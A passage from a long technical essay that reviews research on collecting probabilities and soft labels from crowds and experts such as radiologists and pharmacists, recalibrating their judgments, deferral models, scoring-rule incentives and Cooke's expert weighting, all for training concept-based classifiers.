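If 70 out of 100 people say that a photograph shows a cat, the developer can use 70% as a soft label, although nobody stated a probability. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). They had online workers each sort 200 of 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 answers from 2,571 people, or about 51 per photograph. At $1.50 per worker, the wages came to about 39 cents per photograph.

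The researchers trained eight types of image classifier, once on the vote shares and once on ordinary single labels. Training on the vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of deliberately dissimilar images. Cross-entropy improved much more, falling by 29% on the first set and 38% on the second. The classifiers trained on vote shares were far less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

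Using vote shares in place of elicited probabilities works only if people disagree. Peterson and colleagues chose low-resolution images partly because people make so few mistakes on sharp ones that a few dozen answers reveal little. The method also takes many people per item. Three radiologists can produce only four vote shares (0%, 33%, 67% and 100%), and no clinic will have 51 radiologists read each film.

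Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, tested whether a few people who state probabilities can replace a crowd of voters. They recruited 248 people online to label 1,000 of the CIFAR-10H photographs, mostly ones on which the voters had disagreed. For each photograph, a person named the most likely category and its probability, optionally did the same for a second category, and marked any categories that were definitely wrong. If someone said 70% truck and 20% automobile, the researchers spread the remaining 10% over the categories that person had not ruled out. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10S, has about six labels per photograph.

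The researchers trained classifiers on 7,000 photographs, 900 with soft labels and the rest with plain ones. They measured test loss as the cross-entropy against the CIFAR-10H vote shares for other photographs. The loss was 2.03 with plain labels throughout, 1.33 with averaged votes from 51 people as the soft labels, and 1.37 with averaged probabilities from six people. Both kinds of soft label gave slightly lower losses when training used one randomly chosen person's answer at a time. The next table compares them in that setting. The times in its two middle rows are estimates.

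| What people provided | People per photograph | Total time per photograph | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category each (CIFAR-10H) | 51 | 92 seconds | 1.293 |
| Two most likely categories, no probabilities | 6 | 77 seconds | 1.300 |
| The same two, with probabilities | 6 | 154 seconds | 1.287 |
| The same, plus the categories ruled out (CIFAR-10S) | 6 | 192 seconds | 1.281 |

Six people giving probabilities did as well as 51 people voting, but took about twice as long in total, because each full answer took 32 seconds and each vote took 1.8. Collins, Bhatt and Weller acknowledge that their method has no clear advantage once they count total time. They conclude that the probabilities themselves are useful, but the differences between the last three rows are well within the margins of error. Most of the benefit may come from letting people name a second possibility.

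Elicited probabilities compare better on time when the labelers are experts. A radiologist spends most of her time reading the film, whichever kind of answer she gives. If she needs two minutes to read it, adding a probability might take ten more seconds, while a second radiologist's vote would take another two minutes. In CIFAR-10S, stated probabilities also had their greatest advantage over votes when only one or two people labeled each photograph.

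### When a split vote is not the same as doubt

A vote share measures disagreement between people, and a stated probability measures one person's doubt. The two can differ greatly, as these examples with ten radiologists show. Each radiologist says yes if she thinks a lesion is more likely than not.

| What the ten radiologists believe | Share who say yes | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| All think 70% | 100% | 70% |
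| All think 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Five think 95%, five think 5% | 50% | 50% |

The first two cases can arise when the film is unclear, for instance when the heart hides the spot. Everyone is unsure for the same reason, so they all vote the same way and the label doesn't show their doubt. Collins, Bhatt and Weller point out that a photograph could get a unanimous vote even if every voter was only 51% sure.

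In the third case, each radiologist is fairly sure, but they may disagree about what counts as a lesion. A clinic that asked only one of them would get 95% or 5% and never learn of the dispute. Asking several would reveal it, whether they gave votes or probabilities. This is a good reason to ask more than one person, but not a reason to collect votes instead of probabilities.

A vote share also differs from the probability that a lesion is present. Suppose lesions occur on 4% of films and each radiologist is right 80% of the time, whether or not a lesion is present. If seven out of ten say yes and their errors are independent, the odds of a lesion are (0.04/0.96) × 4⁷/4³ ≈ 10.7, or a probability of 91%. In practice their errors are correlated, because they read the same film, so the right probability depends on how strong the correlation is. Estimating this requires some films with known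 answers.

Some medical researchers instead aim for agreement with experts. *TwinTrack* (2026) adjusts a model that marks tumours on CT scans so that its probability at each point matches the share of five experts who marked tumour there. This brought the model's probabilities much closer to the experts' shares in probability ranges that contain few points, so the expected calibration error hardly changed. A model adjusted this way can still be wrong wherever the experts share a mistake.

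Software can also estimate how reliable each voter is without any known answers. Nguyen (2014), in *Efficient Learning with Soft Label Information and Multiple Annotators*, describes a method by Dawid and Skene that estimates the true labels from the votes, giving more weight to people with lower estimated error rates, then re-estimates the error rates from those labels and repeats. This resembles Cooke's performance weighting without seed questions, but it rewards agreement with the others, so it gives less weight to a radiologist who alone sees what is really there. Nguyen adds that a later version of the method clearly beats a simple majority vote only with more than about 40 annotators, which is unrealistic when the annotators are doctors.

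### Graded labels from three pharmacists

Nguyen also worked with Hamed Valizadegan and Milos Hauskrecht on one of the few studies in which clinicians gave graded labels for training a model. Three clinical pharmacists reviewed 377 cases from the records of heart surgery patients and judged whether each patient was at risk of a dangerous immune reaction to the blood thinner heparin. They rated the strength of the evidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers treated this rating as a probability. They also said whether they agreed or disagreed with an alert about the patient, and whether they did so strongly or weakly. The plain label was whether they agreed.

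| | Average rating when agreeing with the alert | Average rating when disagreeing | Strongly agreed | Weakly agreed | Weakly disagreed | Strongly disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist 1 | 51% | 14% | 3 | 85 | 141 | 148 |
| Pharmacist 2 | 59% | 28% | 0 | 53 | 235 | 89 |
| Pharmacist 3 | 48% | 39% | 1 | 105 | 181 | 90 |

The researchers trained a separate set of models for each pharmacist, on between 20 and 250 cases, and tested how well the models ranked new cases. For all three pharmacists, models trained to reproduce the raw 0–100 ratings did worse than models trained on plain labels. Another type of model used the plain labels and only the order of the ratings. If a pharmacist rated one patient at 60 and another at 40, the training penalised the model for ranking the second patient higher, but ignored the size of the gap. These models did better than the plain-label models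 for the first two pharmacists and about as well for the third, whose ratings separated the cases least. Using the order of the four verbal grades improved on plain labels for all three.

The study supports both critics and defenders of elicitation. Taking people's numbers at face value was worse than not having them, as critics would expect. But the ratings still contained useful information, and they might have been better if the pharmacists had been paid for accuracy or given feedback. The four grades did best, perhaps because the pharmacists could use them more consistently.

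The published version, *Learning classification models with soft-label information*, reports the largest gain when there were few training cases. In a simulation, *Learning with Confidence* likewise found soft labels particularly valuable for small samples and for data in which one answer is much rarer than the other, as with lung lesions.

However, the tests were seriously limited because they measured how well each model predicted the same pharmacist's plain answers, not how well it predicted whether patients developed the reaction. Pairs of pharmacists agreed on only 77% to 85% of cases, so some of their plain answers must have been wrong, and a model could do well on the tests by learning one pharmacist's mistakes.

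### Correcting the numbers afterwards

When pharmacist 3 disagreed with an alert, their average rating was 39%, much closer to pharmacist 1's average when agreeing than when disagreeing. If people use the scale differently but consistently, a statistician can adjust their numbers instead of retraining the people. The statistician fits a curve relating each person's past probabilities to what turned out to be true, then uses it to correct that person's new answers.

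Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, call such a curve a calibration map. A common version is Platt scaling, which uses logistic regression. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of forecasting by language models, writes it as

corrected log-odds = *a* × (stated log-odds) + *b*.

A slope *a* below 1 makes probabilities less extreme, and a negative intercept *b* lowers them all. Suppose a radiologist's past films give *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.69. The correction then takes the square root of her stated odds and halves it. When she says 90%, her odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1 and then 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

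| She says | 90% | 70% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected probability | 60% | 43% | 33% | 20% | 5% |

In the invented model of malignancy used earlier, replacing her 70% with 43% would lower the probability of cancer from 45% to 22%. The formula can't handle answers of exactly 0% or 100%, because their log-odds are infinite, and people often give these answers. The statistician can move them slightly towards 50%, or use histogram binning, which replaces every answer in a range with the share of findings given those answers that were present. Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling because it fits a series of steps that can have any height as long as they never go down.

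The number of past judgments required depends on how much error the clinic will accept. Suppose this radiologist has judged 100 films with known answers, rating 20 each at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The corrected value of 43% then has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, which would fall to about 6 points with 400 films. Using only the 20 films she rated at 70% would give a margin of about 22 points. The fitted curve gives a smaller margin because it also uses her other answers, but its correction will be wrong if her errors do not follow its shape.

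One curve per person may not be enough, because a radiologist might be overconfident about nodules and too cautious about pneumonia. In their study of radiologists' reports, Wang and colleagues account for both the radiologist and the condition being described. As with Cooke's test, rare concepts would be the hardest to cover. If the clinic adds extra films with lesions to the set, it has to adjust the intercept before using the curve on ordinary patients.

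Wang and colleagues developed their method for radiologists who write "likely" or "maybe" instead of giving numbers. They represent each phrase by a spread of probabilities, based on a survey of how radiologists understand it. They then look for changes in wording that reduce calibration error without altering too much how often each phrase appears. The result might be advice that a radiologist change 30% of her "likely" verdicts to "maybe". This feedback is useful and requires only existing reports and reference answers. It is less useful for correcting one patient's concept label, because it does not identify which "likely" verdicts to change.

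Platt scaling has a similar limit. As long as its slope is positive, it keeps a person's answers in the same order, and findings she rated equally stay equal. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* compared recalibrating a single forecaster with combining two. In most of its 16 groups of comparisons, the best recalibrated forecaster was less accurate than the best pair. The forecasters were language models, so the result may not hold for radiologists, but it fits the idea that recalibration cannot add information that a second opinion might.

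Combined opinions may also need recalibrating. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) notes that averages of several people's probabilities tend to be underconfident. If two people start from even odds and independent evidence leads each of them to 80%, their average is 80%, but the combined evidence justifies 94%. A recalibration slope above 1 would correct for this.

Recalibration is therefore better used alongside elicitation than in place of it. The radiologist must still give a number or a graded phrase, and recalibration requires known answers, as Cooke's seed questions do. It also works only while her habits stay the same, and Savage warned that they may change if she suspects a hidden correction. A clinic that pays by a scoring rule could tell her about the correction and keep paying her on the numbers she states, so she would have no reason to adjust them to offset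 it.

### Learning when to ask

A concept model could also save the overseer effort by leaving her only the concepts that she is more likely than the model to get right. Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models, by Pugnana and colleagues, give each concept predictor an extra output called "defer". For "lung lesion", the outputs are "present", "absent" and "defer". If "defer" gets the highest score, the radiologist's yes or no replaces the model's prediction. The predictor for the final label also has a "defer" output, so the radiologist can give the diagnosis directly.

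The developer sets a penalty for deferring, *λ*, between 0 and 1. If the model answers by itself, the loss is 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. If it defers, the loss is 1 + *λ* when the person is wrong and *λ* when the person is right. With *λ* = 0.1, asking someone is a tenth as bad as making a mistake. Deferring is therefore best when the model's chance of error exceeds the person's by more than *λ*.

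Computers cannot easily minimise this all-or-nothing loss, so training uses a smoother one. Let *q* be the probability that the network gives to each output. For each training film, the simplest version of the loss adds up

- −log *q*(true answer);
- −(1 − *λ*) log *q*(defer), if the person was right;
- −*λ* [log *q*(present) + log *q*(absent)], if the person was wrong.

Suppose that 60% of films like this one show a lesion and that the radiologist is right about 80% of them. If there is no penalty for deferring, the average loss is smallest when the three outputs are in the proportions 0.6 for "present", 0.4 for "absent" and 0.8 for "defer", so the model defers. With a penalty of *λ*, the proportions become 0.6 + 0.2*λ*, 0.4 + 0.2*λ* and 0.8(1 − *λ*), so the model defers only if *λ* is below 0.2, the same limit as under the all-or-nothing loss. Pugnana and colleagues prove that the two losses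 lead to the same best choices whenever the predictors do not share trainable parameters and the concept and label parts train independently.

They tested the design on three datasets, with mixed results:

- On artificial data with people who were always right, the model supplied about 30% of the final labels itself at *λ* = 0.05 and 83% at *λ* = 0.15. When asking was cheaper still, it left every final label to people.
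- On CIFAR-10H, the researchers used the real votes for the final label but assumed that people were always right about concepts. With free deferral, accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 91.9% when the model could defer only the final label and 90.7% when it could defer only concepts.
- On the CUB bird photographs, the researchers simulated fallible answers about 112 concepts from the original annotators' certainty ratings, and assumed that people always knew the species. Letting the model defer concepts then gave no clear improvement over letting it defer only the species.

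The bird result is the most relevant to overseers, because it is the only one in which people could be wrong about concepts. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that deferring concepts to such people gave no advantage. But the simulated people could answer only yes or no, and the model treated a guess the same as a confident answer, so the experiment can't show whether graded answers would have helped. In one example, the model picked out sensible concepts to ask about. It deferred five of the 112 concepts for a sparrow partly hidden by grass, and without those answers it would have named the wrong species.

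Deferral doesn't require experts to give probabilities, but it does require a record of their plain answers alongside the true ones. The version that Pugnana and colleagues tested also assumes a single expert, so a clinic would have to collect new data for a radiologist with different strengths. The model uses her record to estimate how often she is right about films of a certain kind, but that estimate doesn't reflect whether she found today's film unusually clear or was guessing. A clinic could combine deferral with elicitation by letting the model choose which concepts to ask her about, then asking her for a probability for each.

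In an ordinary concept model, an overseer can correct any concept that looks wrong to her. If she instead answers only when the model defers, she will not see its confident mistakes. A clinic that wants her to catch those would have to let her correct concepts even when the model does not defer.

### Concept labels from machines

Several recent systems avoid asking people about concepts at all, and instead get concept labels from language models and from vision-language models, which process both images and text. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) adds a statistical guarantee to this approach. The language model GPT-3 lists the important features of each class, such as a bird species. A vision-language model called Grounding-DINO then detects those features in each photograph and gives each detection a confidence score. The system uses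 the features that score above a threshold as concept labels.

Li and Huai set the threshold with conformal risk control. They define a loss between 0 and 1 for each photograph's set of concepts and choose a limit *α* for the average loss. They set aside *N* calibration photographs and pick the highest confidence threshold that keeps the average loss on them at or below *α* − (1 − *α*)/*N*. With *α* = 0.2 and 1,000 photographs, that limit is 0.1992. The expected loss on a new photograph is then at most 0.2, if it comes from the same source as the calibration photographs.

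The guarantee's usefulness depends on the loss, and Li and Huai use three. The first falls as the chosen concepts match the image better relative to concepts from other classes, the second as they cover more of the features listed for the correct class, and the third as they become more varied. The system calculates all three from numerical representations of images and text, and nobody checks whether the bird has yellow eyes. Adding a concept never increases any of the losses, even if the concept is false. The bounds therefore ensure that each photograph has enough relevant-looking concepts, but they don't ensure that the concepts are true.

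The labels can still be useful for classification. On the CUB bird dataset, Li and Huai's model identified 75.5% of photographs correctly, compared with 74.4% and 63.4% for two earlier systems that also use machine-generated concepts. In one of their examples, the threshold removed a false label of "yellow eyes". But a model can identify species well even when some of its concepts are false, and those concepts would mislead an overseer who relies on them to check its reasoning.

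The confidence scores of such models need checking too. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested vision-language models on questions about medical images and found them systematically overconfident across model families, sizes and ways of phrasing the question. The paper also applied Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning to the models' scores, but each method requires a set of questions with known answers.

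Li and Huai's method still needs people to label the classes of the training and calibration photographs and to choose the three limits. To guarantee that few concept labels are wrong, a developer would also need people to judge the concepts in the calibration images. Yes-or-no answers might be enough for a clear photograph of a bird, but the person checking the machine may be only 70% sure about a faint shadow on an X-ray, and a yes or no would again hide that doubt. The developer would need far fewer of these judgments than for labelling a whole dataset, so careful elicitation from several experts would be more practical.

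## Whether payment and weighting improve judgments

A developer who lets a machine label the concepts still needs some reliable human judgments to check the labels against. Proper scoring rules and Cooke's weights are both meant to supply such judgments. The theorem supporting scoring rules assumes that people understand the payments and try to maximise them, and the theorem supporting Cooke's weights assumes that the test questions are independent. Neither assumption has held up well when researchers have tested the methods on direct questions, with no concept model involved.

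### Paying for accuracy or not

The older experiments mostly favour payment. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, cite several in which proper rules produced better reports than improper ones, and others in which paying for accuracy beat not paying. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, cite more mixed results, including one study in which the Brier rule beat no payment and another that found no difference. They add that people who earn nothing for accuracy give noisier answers and more default answers such as 50%. The CUB-S annotators, whose pay did not depend on accuracy, seem to have done the same.

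*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) reported less favourable results. It compared simply asking people what they thought with two methods that pay by lottery. One was the binarized scoring rule, in which a person's score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize. The other was BDM, named after its inventors Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The binarized rule took more time and effort than simply asking and led to larger errors. BDM also reduced accuracy, but by less. Skill in reasoning about probabilities helped people under BDM but not under the binarized rule.

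### What happens when people see the payoffs

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson had already found a reason that a rule rewarding honesty might make reports worse. At the University of Pittsburgh, they told students the chance that a randomly selected urn was red, for example 3 in 10, and asked them to report that chance on a slider. An honest answer needed no calculation, so the researchers could count any other number as a false report. Each student did this ten times, with chances between 20% and 80%, and could win $8 under the binarized rule.

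The researchers told all the students that an honest report gave the best chance of winning. They varied what else the students learned about the payoffs, with about 60 students in each group.

| What students learned about the payoffs | False reports, all questions | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that honesty pays | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Also a short description of how the lottery works | 24.5% | 27.8% |
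| Also the chance of winning for any report they considered | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| All of this, with a calculator to work out the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Half of the students who knew only that honest reporting was in their interest were truthful in all ten rounds, compared with 15% of those who saw the exact payoffs. The second group's false reports were off by 17 percentage points on average and moved towards 50% more often than towards the nearer extreme. Another group started without the payoffs but learned after each round what chance of winning they had earned. The share of false reports in that group rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

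The payoffs for a rare finding show why people might report a probability other than the one they believe. Suppose a radiologist believes there is a 4% chance of a lesion. If she reports 4%, she has an 8% chance of winning the prize if the lesion is there and a 99.8% chance if it is not. If she reports 14%, those chances become 26% and 98%. Reporting 14% can look better because it greatly improves her chance of winning if there is a lesion and only slightly reduces it if there isn't. But it lowers her overall chance of winning by one percentage point, which costs her 8 cents on average if the prize is $8.

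The calculator helped by combining the two chances for people. Comparing the groups, Danz and colleagues estimate that difficulty combining the chances explains about a quarter of the false reports on questions where the true chance was not 50%. They estimate that about 38% would have happened without any payoff information, and that some other feature of the payoffs, perhaps the appeal of insurance, explains the rest. Risk aversion, which the lottery is supposed to make harmless, did not predict who misreported. In a separate test, 162 people chose among the same pairs of winning chances with no mention of beliefs, and most did not pick the pair with the best overall chance.

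Payment could help more when a judgment takes effort, but students who saw the payoffs also did worse on a harder task, though the harm was smaller than when they reported a number they had just read. In the harder task, the same students saw balls drawn from the urn and had to revise their answers. In the group that saw the payoffs, 33% of the revised answers were more than 15 points off, compared with 25–28% in most of the other conditions.

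It also appeared with people's beliefs about themselves. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of confidence, in which people judge how they ranked in an arithmetic contest. Without payoff information, men rated their chance of having come first 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. With payoff information, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Such a rule could hide real differences between annotators' graded labels in the same way.

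The Pittsburgh questions included no chances below 20%, so they provide little evidence about rare lesions. But reports moved further toward 50% when the chance was 20% or 80% (29% of the way on average) than when it was 30% or 70% (15%). If reports also moved 29% of the way for a belief of 4%, the average report would be 17%, which is far too high for a usable concept label.

### Replications and simpler payments

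*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa) reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards 50%. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found that revealing the payoffs also increased false reports under BDM, and attributed this to misunderstanding. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviewed experiments of this kind and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers.

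Healy and Kagel got quite different results. They had people answer alone and also in pairs who discussed each answer by typed chat, so they could check whether a pair believed one number and entered another. The chats contained little evidence of deliberate misreporting. On an easy question whose answer was 60%, 97% of people answering alone were right under the binarized rule, and 92% were right when they did not see the payoffs. Healy and Kagel also tried a linear rule, under which anyone who believes 60% does best to report 100%, but 90% of people answering alone still reported 60%. They think that most people are reluctant to lie and take little notice of the incentives. They attribute the errors on hard questions to confusion. In an abstract for a University of Queensland seminar, Healy adds that people often don't form a precise belief, in which case no payment can extract one.

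The interface may explain much of the disagreement. The Pittsburgh students moved a slider while the payoffs changed on the screen, and Healy and Kagel's participants typed in a number. Still, neither team found a clear benefit from showing people the payoffs. Researchers have proposed or used several simpler arrangements:

- **Say that honesty pays and keep the formula for those who ask.** At Pittsburgh, one student in 60 asked. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* calls this the "intimidation method". *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) also describes an experiment in which it produced more accurate reports than proper scoring. Danz and colleagues got their most honest reports this way but were uneasy about it, because the incentives then do none of the work. The statement must also be true, and under a plain Brier payment it is not true for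 a risk-averse person.
- **Use a price list.** In each row of a list, the radiologist chooses between $8 if the lesion is there and a lottery with a stated chance of $8, which rises from 1% to 100%. The row where she switches to the lottery gives her probability, and one row picked at random decides her pay. If she lies, she gets the option she likes less in some rows, so she never has to combine two chances. Healy and Kagel recommend this method, with the explanation in the instructions and not on the answer screen. Small errors cost her only half as much as under the binarized rule, however.
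- **Ask for less.** Danz and colleagues suggest paying people for naming the likeliest outcome, or for saying whether a probability is above a cut-off or in which of a few ranges it lies. Naming the likeliest outcome would turn a radiologist's 70% into a plain yes. Ranges would keep some of her doubt, and a clinic could make them narrow near the probability at which it orders a scan.
- **Pay for being close.** Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, paid $3 for any answer within three points of the correct probability, partly because of the Pittsburgh findings. This works only if the experimenter knows the correct probability, which nobody knows for a single film. A clinic could use it for a count, such as how many films in a batch of 200 show a lesion.

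Under the Brier payment of $1 per film discussed earlier, a radiologist who misreports her probability by ten percentage points loses one cent on average. No busy clinician will study a payoff table for a cent, and glancing at the table might push her reports towards 50%. A clinic would do better to explain the payment once, keep the payoffs off the screen where she reads films, and give her feedback on her calibration instead of her winnings. This is an inference from studies of students and online participants. Radiologists may respond differently because they have professional reputations and face consequences for missed cancers.

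### Testing the weights on new questions

In 2008, Cooke and Louis Goossens published a database of 45 studies that had used the Classical Model. In most of them, the performance-weighted judgment scored better than the equal-weighted one. But this comparison was in-sample, meaning that the judgments were scored on the same seed questions used to set the weights. This favors the performance-weighted judgment, because the analyst picks the cut-off that makes it score best on those questions. An out-of-sample test uses some questions to set the weights and others to score the judgment.

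Critics also objected that the comparison scored each pool by its calibration score times its information score, the same product that the Classical Model uses to choose its cut-off. A user who cares about another measure, such as the error of the best estimate, learns little from this comparison. Testing on new questions removes the Classical Model's in-sample advantage but does not address this objection to the measure.

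In a 2008 comment, Robert Clemen tested performance weights on seed questions that had not been used to set them. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020), he found that performance weights gave more informative but less well-calibrated judgments than equal weights, and that relying on the single best expert was worse than either. Lin and Cheng found in 2009 that performance weights and equal weights did about equally well.

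Cooke objected that the simplest out-of-sample test, in which the analyst leaves out one seed at a time, unfairly penalises performance weights. Suppose two equally informative experts each have the pattern 2, 3, 3, 2 on ten seeds, which gives both a calibration score of 0.10. On one seed, the truth fell below expert A's range but inside expert B's. If the analyst leaves that seed out, A has one miss fewer and scores 0.27, while B has one success fewer and scores 0.06. A therefore gets over four times B's weight on the seed that A got wrong.

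Abigail Colson and Cooke used larger test sets in their 2017 cross-validation. For each of 33 newer studies, they set the experts' weights using 80% of the seed questions, scored the pooled judgments on the other 20%, and averaged the scores over all such splits. Performance weights had a higher product of calibration and information than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand.

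However, the equal-weighted pools were better calibrated. With 80% of the seeds used for training, the performance-weighted pools had about three quarters of the equal-weighted calibration score but were about twice as informative, so the product of their two scores was higher. Small test sets add to the advantage of narrow ranges. In a study with ten seeds, this split leaves only two for testing, and a pool whose 90% range misses one of them can still get a calibration score of 0.19. The Classical Model arguably gives sharper judgments for a modest loss of calibration, but a concept model needs well-calibrated probabilities, so the loss may matter more to its developer than the gain.

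A simulation by Calleo uses a different measure, a proper scoring rule for quantiles. Eight artificial experts answered 20 seed questions and then 40 new ones. Performance weights without a cut-off reduced the average loss by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. The standard version, which picks the best cut-off, gained little or nothing because it gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts. This supports Willy Aspinall's practice of setting the cut-off low enough to include every expert. But the artificial experts were built to differ in fixed ways, and it is disputed whether real experts do.

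### Skill or luck

If some experts score better only by luck, their past scores can't help anyone choose weights. Deniz Marti, Thomas Mazzuchi and Cooke tested this possibility, which they called the random expert hypothesis, in 2021. They repeatedly shuffled a panel's answers to each seed question among its members, creating artificial experts who each had a random mixture of real people's answers. If the hypothesis were true, the real experts' scores should look like those of the artificial ones. Across the whole set of studies, they did not, so the researchers rejected the hypothesis.

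Cooke's side takes this as evidence that equal weights waste information. It does show that experts have lasting habits, but those habits don't always reflect lasting skill. Suppose one economist always expects high growth, another always expects low growth, and all the seed questions come from a boom. The optimist will do well on every question and the pessimist badly, and shuffling would destroy that pattern. In a slump, their scores would be reversed.

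Judging experts by their reputation does not avoid the problem. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, note that critics say citation-based weights have low accuracy and often leave out people from industry.

### A small comparison with SHELF

Williams, Wilson and Wilson compared both kinds of weights with SHELF, in which a facilitator helps a group agree on a distribution. Three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten seed questions about how common the disease is and how doctors diagnose it. They first answered alone, then discussed the same questions in a SHELF meeting. For each question, the researchers set the performance weights using the specialists' answers to the other nine.

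| | Quadratic score (higher is better) | Logarithmic loss (lower is better) | Squared error of the median (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 0.64 | 34.9 | 18.8 |
| Performance weights | 0.50 | 36.3 | 14.7 |
| Equal weights | 0.51 | 37.3 | 26.6 |
| Expert 1 | 0.18 | 48.5 | 2,939.8 |
| Expert 2 | 0.19 | 45.9 | 26.9 |
| Expert 3 | 0.29 | 40.2 | 24.7 |

SHELF came first on two measures, and performance weights had the most accurate medians. On the two measures that score whole distributions, equal and performance weights were nearly tied, and every way of combining the experts' judgments beat every individual expert. The ranking could easily change because there were only three experts and ten questions. SHELF also had an advantage because the experts could reconsider their answers. On two questions, they moved closer to the truth after rethinking the time period.

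The weights depended heavily on four questions, which asked for a number of people out of 100,000 instead of a percentage. Expert 1 got no weight, while the other two experts got 0.52 and 0.48. But Expert 1's answers stood out mainly on those four questions, and without them Expert 1 would have had the largest weight, 0.45. Williams and colleagues also print formulas that differ from Cooke's by using one quantity for both information and calibration, so the standard software might have produced different weights.

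Experts often make the same mistakes, which limits how much weighting can improve their pooled judgment. If every expert on a panel overestimates a quantity, the pooled estimate will be too high whatever the weights. Williams and colleagues cite a 2017 review in which 93% of the studies tested had correlations of at least 0.67 between experts.

### When seed questions share a surprise

Clemen thought that the Classical Model probably needs more than ten seeds. Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Adding seeds helps less, however, if the answers tend to surprise all the experts in the same direction.

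Calleo's October 2026 paper studies this problem. One real panel estimated the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight regions. If attacks surge worldwide, the true counts fall in every expert's upper bins for all eight regions. An expert may have given the right probabilities for each region and still fail Cooke's test, because the test counts the single surge as eight separate surprises.

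To measure how much dependence between seeds distorts the test, Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts and counted how many scored below 0.05. If the test were valid, about 5% would. The seeds were points scattered over a square, and the experts' errors at neighbouring points tended to be in the same direction. In the table, the dependence extends three times as far in the "stronger" columns as in the "weaker" one.

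| Seeds | Independent | Weaker dependence | Stronger dependence | Stronger, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 5.6% | 14.3% | 8.9% |
| 30 | 5.2% | 12.8% | 39.1% | 10.8% |
| 50 | 5.9% | 18.7% | 57.1% | 12.9% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 29.0% | 68.4% | 8.9% |

Adding seeds makes the error worse, because the test treats each one as independent evidence. Calleo calculates an effective number of seeds by dividing the actual number by a "design effect", which measures how much the dependence inflates Cooke's statistic for a calibrated expert. The largest design effect in the table is 7.86, which means 100 seeds carry as much information as about 13 independent ones.

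If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least *ρ*, the effective number of seeds for the usual three quantiles also stays below 3.684/*ρ*, however many are used. With a correlation of 0.25, the limit is about 15 independent seeds. The relevant correlation is between the seeds' deviations from the expert's own predictions. An expert who predicts the surge is therefore less affected, and the test is harshest on calibrated experts who know little.

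The simplest correction replaces the actual number in Cooke's formula with the effective number. Cooke's software already has a setting for this, called calibration power, but users had no principled way to choose its value. The correction in the table's last column instead simulates dependent seeds to find the scores a calibrated expert would get.

Calleo then estimated the dependence in three real studies, whose seeds covered several regions and periods:

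| Study | Seeds | Effective number | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 | 8–15 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 | 10–15 |
| Oil and economic growth | 20 | 11 | 8–14 |

A whole panel can still have low scores after the correction. In the study of political violence, all 15 experts originally scored below 0.001, and after correction only one came close to 0.05. One terrorism expert's score rose from 0.015 to 0.079, but the corrected score ranged from 0.017 to 0.145 depending on the assumptions.

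A wider check used 45 published studies with 453 experts, 75% of whom score below 0.05 on Cooke's usual test. If dependence between seed questions halved their effective number in each study, 53% of the experts would still score below 0.05. Dependence therefore doesn't fully explain the experts' poor calibration, though the usual figure may exaggerate how common it is. Dependence also affects the weights. A design effect of 1.25, which cuts the effective number of questions by a fifth, shifts more than 5% of the total weight in 29% of the studies.

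The correction also makes bad experts harder to detect, because the test has less evidence to work with. If an expert's 90% ranges are only 65% as wide as they should be, the test detects this 65% of the time with 30 independent seeds. With moderately dependent seeds, a corrected test detects it about 34% of the time. No correction can fully separate bad luck from a shared bias. When the true values are higher than everyone expected, the panel may be too pessimistic or the year may have been unusual, and one set of answers fits both explanations.

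In the simulation, the corrected weights predicted about as well as the usual ones or slightly worse. The uncorrected test penalises everyone too heavily, but it still penalises clearly bad experts the most. Calleo recommends the correction for interpreting scores and setting cut-offs, not for improving forecasts.

Dependence between questions also weakens the cross-validation evidence for performance weights. If the analyst splits the seed questions at random, questions affected by the same surge end up in both the training and test sets, which rewards experts who happened to be right about that surge. Colson and Cooke's 26 wins out of 33 may therefore overstate how well the weights would work on a new topic. A fairer split would keep related questions in the same set.

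### Fifty-six answers about two pictures

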